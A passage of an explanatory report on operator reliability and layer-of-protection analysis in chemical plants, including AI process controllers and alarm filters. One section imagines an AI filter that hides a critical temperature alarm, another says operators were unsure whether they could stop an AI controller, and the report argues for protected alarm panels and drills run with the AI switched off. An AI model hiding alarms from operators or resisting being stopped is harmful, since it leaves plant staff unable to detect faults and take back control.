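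Analysts will still need models that apply results from one situation to another. With enough data, they might be able to look up an HEP instead of calculating it, but Bye and colleagues had concluded earlier that this would take an enormous number of scenarios. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose only ten conditions matter, such as whether the flows are on the screen, and each is either good or bad. They can combine in 1,024 ways, and showing that the HEP is below 0.01 for every combination would take about 306,000 runs without a failure.

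Levine's networks for the Phoenix method are a recent attempt to build such models from data, including SACADA. Levine compared the results with events at German nuclear plants and with the US study. Some of the networks' probabilities for task load use a multiplier from SPAR-H, so agreement with SPAR-H would be slightly weaker support than it seemed.

None of the crews in the Halden and US studies ran a chemical plant or had an AI adviser. Very little data exists on highly automated operation of any kind. For new reactors in which a few operators will supervise several units, Blackett and colleagues suggest basing the first estimates on simulator studies. Unlike these reactors, the AI-controlled column at Yokkaichi has been running for years, so its owner could start recording how often operators intervene and whether they succeed.

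### Whether results from novices carry over

Most of the evidence on complacency, automation bias and skill fade comes from students, so it matters whether experienced operators behave the same way. In an NRC research programme described in *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022), researchers ran three large experiments in which novices carried out common control-room tasks on a simulator. They then tested formerly licensed operators on a full-scale simulator and report that the results supported the earlier findings.

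To make the comparison possible, a former operator on the research team played the crew's supervisor and kept the sessions as similar as possible to those with novices. Real operators can reach a good outcome in many ways, so this was necessary, but it also removed much of the freedom to choose an approach, which is where experience is likely to help most. At Halden, the crews that found the burst tube did so largely by going beyond the procedure. The NRC's results therefore support using novices to study routine steps, such as finding and reading a gauge, more than to study the diagnosis of a confusing fault. The former operators may also have lost some skill since they gave up their licences, which would make them more like novices than a working crew would be.

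The programme has since found that some responses can be faster when automation acts unless the operator objects than when it waits for approval, but workload is not consistently lower. These studies can help design automated procedures, but they don't provide an HEP for taking over from an AI controller.

### Predicting failure from operators' behaviour

Control systems already record when operators acknowledge alarms, open displays and move valves. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) tested whether these records can predict a failed response to an alarm. They analysed data from 87 of the 92 people in the formaldehyde plant experiment, most of them chemical engineering students.

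The main variables were the number of alarms, response time, the number of displays opened, the alarms acknowledged, the scenario and the kind of support. A Bayesian network correctly classified 89.5% of runs as successes or failures. A logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the variables into a probability, correctly classified 86%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because about 72% of the runs were successes and a model that always predicted success would have been right that often. By the network's estimates, nearly everyone succeeded in the easiest scenario, about 83% in the middle one and only 35% in the hardest. Someone who knew only the scenario could therefore predict failure in the hardest and success in the other two, and be right about 82% of the time. Information about the operators' behaviour and the kind of support added at most about seven percentage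 points to the accuracy.

The number of alarms was the network's most informative variable, but it was counted over the whole session. In the hardest scenario, Amazu and colleagues defined a failure as reaching the highest temperature alarm in the reactor, so each failure added at least one alarm to the count. The network was therefore partly detecting failures that had already happened. To warn a supervisor in time, it would have to use only control-system data from, say, the first five minutes.

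Amazu and colleagues validated the network by splitting the data at random 1,000 times, each time training it on one part and testing it on the other. This checks that the result does not depend on a particular split, but every split uses the same plant, faults and group of people. Each person contributed three runs, so some of a person's runs could be in the training data and others in the test data. A better test would use operators and a fault that were not in the training data.

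The two models also disagree about AI support. In the hardest scenario they estimated these chances of success:

| Support | Bayesian network | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Unranked alarms, paper procedures | 22% | 31% |
| Ranked alarms, paper procedures | 52% | 38% |
| Ranked alarms, on-screen procedures | 36% | 43% |
| The same, with AI support | 31% | 45% |

The regression appears to have treated the four groups as points on a scale from one to four, which favours a steady rise or fall. The network had no such restriction and put the AI group third. The observed difference in failures between the last two groups was not statistically significant, so the data do not show whether the AI helped or harmed people in this scenario.

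Failures would also be much rarer in a plant than in the experiment. The network detected 78% of failures and wrongly flagged about 6% of successes. If 4% of real responses failed and the network worked equally well, only 36% of its warnings would be correct. That might be acceptable if a warning only prompted the supervisor to check, but not if it took control away from the operator.

### Crews made of language models

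Real crews are expensive to study, so some researchers have simulated them with language models. *TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) recreated the control rooms at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. In each simulation, three copies of a language model played crew members, with instructions about their knowledge, rank and typical behaviour under stress. The program gave them reports from the plant in the historical order, and they discussed what to do.

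Another copy of the language model scored each discussion on measures such as how long the crew took to reach the right diagnosis and how far its members suppressed their doubts. A run passed if all the relevant scores were close to the historical record. After excluding eight runs with unreadable scores, Xiao and colleagues reported that ten of 23 runs passed for Three Mile Island (43.5%) and ten of 19 for Chernobyl (52.6%). In the Three Mile Island runs that passed, the simulated crew took an average of 134.8 minutes to reach the diagnosis, compared with 138 minutes for the real crew.

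That match is weak evidence of prediction because the simulation included a hidden moderator. If an agent diagnosed the fault too early or challenged a superior when the real person had not, the moderator privately prompted it to behave more like that person. In trial runs without the moderator, the agents tended to recover too soon, so the moderator helped produce the delay that Xiao and colleagues compared with the historical record. They see the moderator as a stand-in for the social pressures in a real control room, but an analyst studying a future accident would have no such record for deciding when the moderator should step in.

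The language model's training data probably also included accounts of both accidents. Both crews failed, so a simulation in which every crew always failed could have matched the main outcomes. To estimate an HEP, a simulation must also show how often crews succeed.

Xiao and colleagues argue that the pass rates understate how realistic the simulation is. All 22 failures were on one measure, the share of incorrect procedural decisions, which the scoring model rated anywhere from 0% to 100%. Better scoring might well raise the pass rate, but it would not make the test independent of the historical record.

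A repeat of the Halden study would be a much better test. Researchers would have to use new scenarios, since the old results are public, and run the simulated crews without a moderator before any real crew had tried the scenarios. In the burst-tube scenarios, a good simulation would have shown about half the crews failing the harder version and almost none failing the simple one.

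## When an operator's response can count as a safeguard

A company has to decide what protection the debutaniser needs long before anyone has tested enough operators to know how often they fail. A common way to decide is layer of protection analysis (LOPA). Analysts take an event that could start an accident, such as an instrument failure, and multiply its frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed:

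accident frequency = f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here f is the number of initiating events per year, and each p is the probability that one protection layer fails. A protection layer is a safeguard that can stop the sequence without relying on the others. If two layers share a sensor or a person, the product is too small.

IEC 61511, the international standard for safety instrumented systems in process plants, includes a worked example in which a reactor loses its cooling water and high pressure could burst a plastic column above it. The example is from the British Standards Institution's *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (2003), an edition since replaced.

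| Event or failure | Value |
|---|---|
| Cooling water fails | 0.1 per year |
| Something ignites the vapour | 0.1 |
| Temperature controller fails to cut the steam | 0.1 |
| Operator fails to respond to the low-flow alarm | 0.1 |
| Someone is in the area | 0.1 |
| Relief valve fails | 0.01 |
| Product | 0.0000001 per year |

The analysts count the alarm as a safeguard because its flow transmitter feeds a different controller from the one the temperature loop uses, and an operator is always in the control room.

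The analysts in the standard's example then consider a second cause, a failure of the steam control loop, and still take credit for the low-cooling-water alarm, which would not sound because the water is flowing normally. The reactor's high-pressure alarm might warn the operator, but it shares a transmitter with an automatic trip. Without the alarm credit, the estimated frequency before counting that trip would be 0.00001 a year instead of 0.000001.

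### What the usual credit requires

The usual failure probability assumed for an operator's response to an alarm is 0.1, or one failure in ten. The UK Health and Safety Executive (HSE) calls this typical of a well-designed system and considers 0.01 the best a company could achieve with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. The 0.1 figure is more a convention than a measurement. The standard's table of typical values gives 0.0001 to 0.01 for a trained person not under stress and 0.5 to 1 for a person under stress. An operator dealing with a flooding column could fall into either category.

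The most detailed conditions are in *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which the Process Safety Leadership Group wrote after the Buncefield explosion. The credit for an operator's response covers four elements: the sensor, the device that announces the alarm, the operator, and the valve or pump that the operator uses. In a simple analysis, none of them may be part of the initiating event or of another layer. All four must work, so if the equipment fails 3% of the time, the operator can fail no more than about 7% of the time if the total is to stay within 10%.

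The operator has to notice the alarm, diagnose the fault, plan a response and carry it out before an accident becomes unavoidable. Analysts should allow enough time for a new operator, or for an experienced one who has never seen this alarm. They should also hesitate to claim any credit if the operator has to ask a supervisor what to do.

Engineers can often give operators more time by setting the alarm to sound earlier. In one of the group's examples, a tank fills at 1,200 cubic metres an hour. To allow five minutes for a response, the high-level alarm has to sound 100 cubic metres, or 20 centimetres, below the level at which the pump trips. The debutaniser fills at 40 cubic metres an hour. To give the operator 30 minutes instead of 15, its alarm would have to sound when the column still had room for 20 cubic metres instead of 10.

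EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems, adds conditions for alarms that safety depends on. As HSE summarises them, each alarm needs a written response that is simple, obvious and always the same, and operators must have trained in it. The alarm must have the highest priority, look different from other alarms and stay on view while it is active.

A company that wants more credit than 0.1 has to treat the alarm as part of a safety instrumented system and formally estimate the human error probability for each of the operator's four sub-tasks. Even then, under EEMUA's advice, it can't claim the level of reliability that begins at 0.01. A HEART estimate of 0.008 for the debutaniser wouldn't justify more credit by itself, but an estimate of 0.29 is a good reason to claim less. This caution seems right, given how much the methods disagreed. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety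 Functions*, a guide for inspectors, doesn't assign reliabilities to operators, because methods such as HEART need an expert and are prone to user error.

Companies often claim this credit, and Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether they do enough to ensure that the response works 90% of the time. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* describes a tool that checks this by comparing the time an operator needs to decide and act with the time available. This check is worth doing for every credited alarm, because it is easy to enter the default value in a spreadsheet without testing whether it applies.

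### The debutaniser's alarm

Suppose the debutaniser's level control fails once in ten years in a way that fills the column. This is a reasonable starting frequency, because HSE accepts no claimed failure rate below 0.00001 an hour, or 0.088 a year, for a control system not designed as a safety system.

If the operator fails too, an automatic trip has to stop the feed. If the company accepts one overflow in 5,000 years, or 0.0002 a year, the trip's failure probability can be at most 0.0002 divided by the number of times a year the column is expected to reach the trip. IEC 61511 sorts trips by safety integrity level (SIL). SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, and SIL 2 from 0.01 down to 0.001.

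| Alarm response | Probability that it fails | Demands on the trip per year | Trip may fail at most | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual credit | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | SIL 1 |
| New operator, by the SPAR-H estimate | 0.29 | 0.029 | 0.007 | SIL 2 |
| Alarm fed by the faulty level transmitter | 1 | 0.1 | 0.002 | SIL 2 |

A company that assumed 0.1 and installed the cheaper trip would have an overflow frequency of about 0.0006 a year with a new operator, nearly three times what it had accepted. If the alarm relied on the faulty transmitter, the frequency would be ten times the accepted figure.

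The debutaniser's temperature alarm has its own sensor, so it passes that test. The operator's action is less clearly independent, because it begins with taking the feed controller off advanced process control. An analyst should check that the operator can do this even if the software has frozen.

The Process Improvement Institute (2026) applies the same rule to a plant that draws liquid from a row of spherical tanks, where the operator fails to switch from a tank that is running low. The ordinary level alarm gets no credit, because the level indication is part of the cause. An alarm from a separate transmitter in the safety system might get credit, since the operator would have more than an hour to switch. But the person who answers that alarm may well be the one who forgot to switch, and an analyst would have to justify counting the same person twice under the stricter fuel-storage rule.

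An alarm taken from the safety system's transmitter also shares a point of failure with any trip that uses that transmitter. If the trip fails once in 100 demands, half of those failures are in the transmitter, and the alarm's failure probability is 0.1, then the probability that both fail is about 0.0055. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.01 gives only 0.001 because it ignores the failures that disable both. A third transmitter, used only for the alarm, would remove this shared point of failure.

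### When AI controls the process and filters its alarms

An AI system could be involved in several parts of the alarm response at once. It might run the column, estimate a temperature that no instrument measures, select which alarms to display and recommend actions to the operator. If one faulty level transmitter feeds all these functions, they can fail together.

Suppose an AI controller holds the debutaniser's level and an AI filter hides alarms that look unimportant. The transmitter drifts low, and the controller lets the column fill. The temperature alarm then reaches the filter, which also uses the level reading. Because the level looks normal, the filter classes the low temperature as a brief disturbance and hides the alarm. If s is the probability that the filter hides it, and the operator and equipment otherwise fail one time in ten, the layer fails with probability

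1 − (1 − s)(1 − 0.1) = 0.1 + 0.9s

A supplier might report that the filter hides 1% of important alarms, but the analyst can't tell from that average how often it hides this particular alarm. If it does so 1% of the time, there would be 0.011 demands a year on the trip, hardly more than before. If it hides the alarm half the time, the figure is 0.055, and if it always does, the alarm gives no protection.

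Process engineers already have rules for ordinary control systems that share functions in this way. In its LOPA book, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE) credits the control system with a 0.1 probability of failure on demand only if the system had no part in the initiating event. According to Kenexis, an engineering consultancy, the standard also limits the control system to two items in any one scenario. An AI controller that starts the sequence and an alarm on the same system would use up both. A hot standby, which is a second controller waiting to take over, does not count as redundancy, and neither would a second copy of the same AI model.

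The simplest approach in the fuel-storage guidance gives no credit to anything that depends on a control system whose failure started the sequence. Some analysts find this too strict, because a control system has many parts and a fault in one may leave the rest working. They can claim credit for an operator's response to an alarm if they show that the alarm does not use the failed part. This is much harder to show for a learned model, which has no separate component for each function.

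Filtering alarms can still help operators, and it would have helped the crew at Toledo. The plant could let the AI sort the ordinary alarms, while the few credited ones go straight to a separate panel that the AI can't silence.

A good record doesn't justify assuming a lower failure rate for an AI controller, at least not soon. Even if the Yokkaichi controller has had no failure in four years, that rules out only failure rates above about 0.75 a year at 95% confidence. It would take about 34 years without a failure to support the rate of 0.00001 an hour that HSE allows for an ordinary control system.

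### The staffing assessment of 2001

LOPA assigns the operator's response a single probability of failure, which doesn't account for who is in the control room or what else they have to do. HSE commissioned a method for assessing these factors after it saw chemical companies cutting their operating teams. *Assessing the safety of staffing arrangements for process operations* (Brabazon and Conlin, 2001) describes the method, which is designed to show when a site has too few people to control a hazardous event but doesn't calculate how many it needs.

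Assessors choose the worst scenarios and work through eight trees of yes/no questions. The first three trees cover detecting the problem in time, and the other five cover diagnosing it and recovering. In one tree, assessors first ask whether the operator ever leaves the control room. If so, they ask whether a scenario could become unrecoverable while the operator is away, how an alarm would reach the operator, whether that device can fail, and whether there is a backup. A site fails the tree if it has no good answer to these questions.

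The assessors also grade the site's training, teamwork and management on ladders that run from poor to best practice, with a line marking what is acceptable. A site is acceptable on teamwork if support staff are nearby and have a defined role. It ranks four rungs higher if past incidents or dry runs have proved that the team can recover in time. On the training ladder, regular simulator or tabletop exercises are two rungs above the line. A site can therefore be acceptable on both ladders without having rehearsed the emergency. The trees include a question about whether recovery is feasible in the time available, but assessors may answer it with a calculation.

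Several questions carry over to AI-run plants with small changes:

| What the 2001 method asks | What an AI-run plant should add |
|---|---|
| Can the operator detect the problem in time? | Could the AI hide it until too little time is left? |
| Is the information for diagnosis accessible and correct? | Is it still there when the AI's screens are blank or wrong? |
| Can the people who are needed arrive in time? | Has any of them run this unit without the AI? |
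| Can the operator finish the recovery in time? | Does that include finding out what the AI was doing? |

To pass the existing ladder for situation awareness, operators must be able to judge the state of the plant in an upset without relying on support. If the AI counts as support, a crew that needs its summary to understand the plant would fail. Another ladder tests whether operators fear a reprimand for starting a costly recovery by mistake. Some operators at Yokkaichi were unsure whether they could stop the AI, so a plant should settle that question in writing before it installs an AI.

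Brabazon and Conlin recommend a new assessment whenever the control hardware or alarm software changes, and another within six months of the change. Their minimum list for such changes includes awareness, teamwork and fatigue, but leaves out training. This is a serious gap for an AI controller, because the operators lose practice. The Energy Institute's *Safe Staffing Arrangements* (2004) added a ladder for automated plants, with questions for both operators and managers, but it long predates AI controllers. SINTEF's *CRIOP* (2025), a Norwegian method for control centres, combines checklists with scenarios that operators, designers and managers work through together.

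### A timed drill without the AI

The best addition to the staffing assessment would be a timed drill. A trainer switches off the AI on a simulator, introduces a fault and measures how long the crew takes to steady the column after the alarm. The plant compares this with the time before the point of no return. A crew that takes 14 of the 15 minutes available has passed, but the plant would be unwise to rely on a one-minute margin, especially since people in a drill expect trouble.

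Twenty operators who each faced two different faults a year could complete the 29 faultless runs needed to support the usual credit of 0.1 within a year, although the result would be an average over the faults. If one run failed, the plant would need 45 successes in 46. A credit of 0.01 would take about ten times as many runs, which is another reason not to claim it.

A drill that switches the AI off tests only one kind of failure. In Human Reliability's *AI Agents and Human Performance*, Dominic Furniss, a human factors consultant, suggests asking whether a partial failure is obvious and whether people can carry on safely. The drill should include some runs in which the AI freezes and others in which it keeps working but gives wrong advice. The AutoCAMS students who had practised with faults that the automation missed were still misled when it gave a wrong diagnosis.

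A drill on one column may also not reveal a shortage of operators. At Yokkaichi's old rate of four manual adjustments an hour, and with three minutes for each (an invented figure), one column would need 12 minutes of work an hour. If an AI server running five such columns failed, one operator could have 60 minutes of adjustments to make every hour and no time for anything else. The outage might last for days while engineers looked for the cause, so the plant should also check whether later shifts could cope.

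Brabazon and Conlin note that hiring more staff is not the only remedy if the crew fails. The company could reassign tasks, change procedures or improve the controls. It could also add an automatic trip and stop counting the operator's response as a safeguard, which may be the most honest answer for a fast process.

### Legal duties and guidance

Most of these rules are not law. In Britain, the Health and Safety at Work Act and the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations are binding, and the Regulations require companies to take all measures necessary to prevent major accidents. HSE lists IEC 61511 and the alarm standard BS EN 62682 separately, as relevant good practice that its inspectors use to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. That guidance dates from December 2020, before the Yokkaichi trial, so inspectors have to apply general rules to AI alarm filters.

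The 2001 report on the staffing method does not necessarily reflect HSE policy, but HSE calls it essential guidance for assessing staffing before and after a change on its *Human factors* pages. According to the Energy Institute, HSE will accept equally effective alternatives.

In the United States, the binding federal process safety management rule requires companies to review changes to technology before making them, which should cover a new AI controller. It also requires refresher training for operators at least every three years, a long interval for a skill that students partly lost in two weeks.

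Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires suppliers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them, stop them safely and remain aware of automation bias. Awareness is a weak safeguard, since many of the AutoCAMS students followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning. Article 26 may do more for safety, because it requires companies that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A timed drill would be good evidence of competence.

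Many chemical plants may fall outside these duties. The Act as adopted in 2024 lists AI used as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but not in refineries or chemical works. The duties could still apply to those plants if the AI is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as pressure equipment, that need approval from an outside body. A company might argue that an AI controller is not a safety component when an independent trip can stop the process without it. If regulators agreed, Article 14 would not cover a controller like Yokkaichi's even in Europe.

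An amendment in force since July 2026 also postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).
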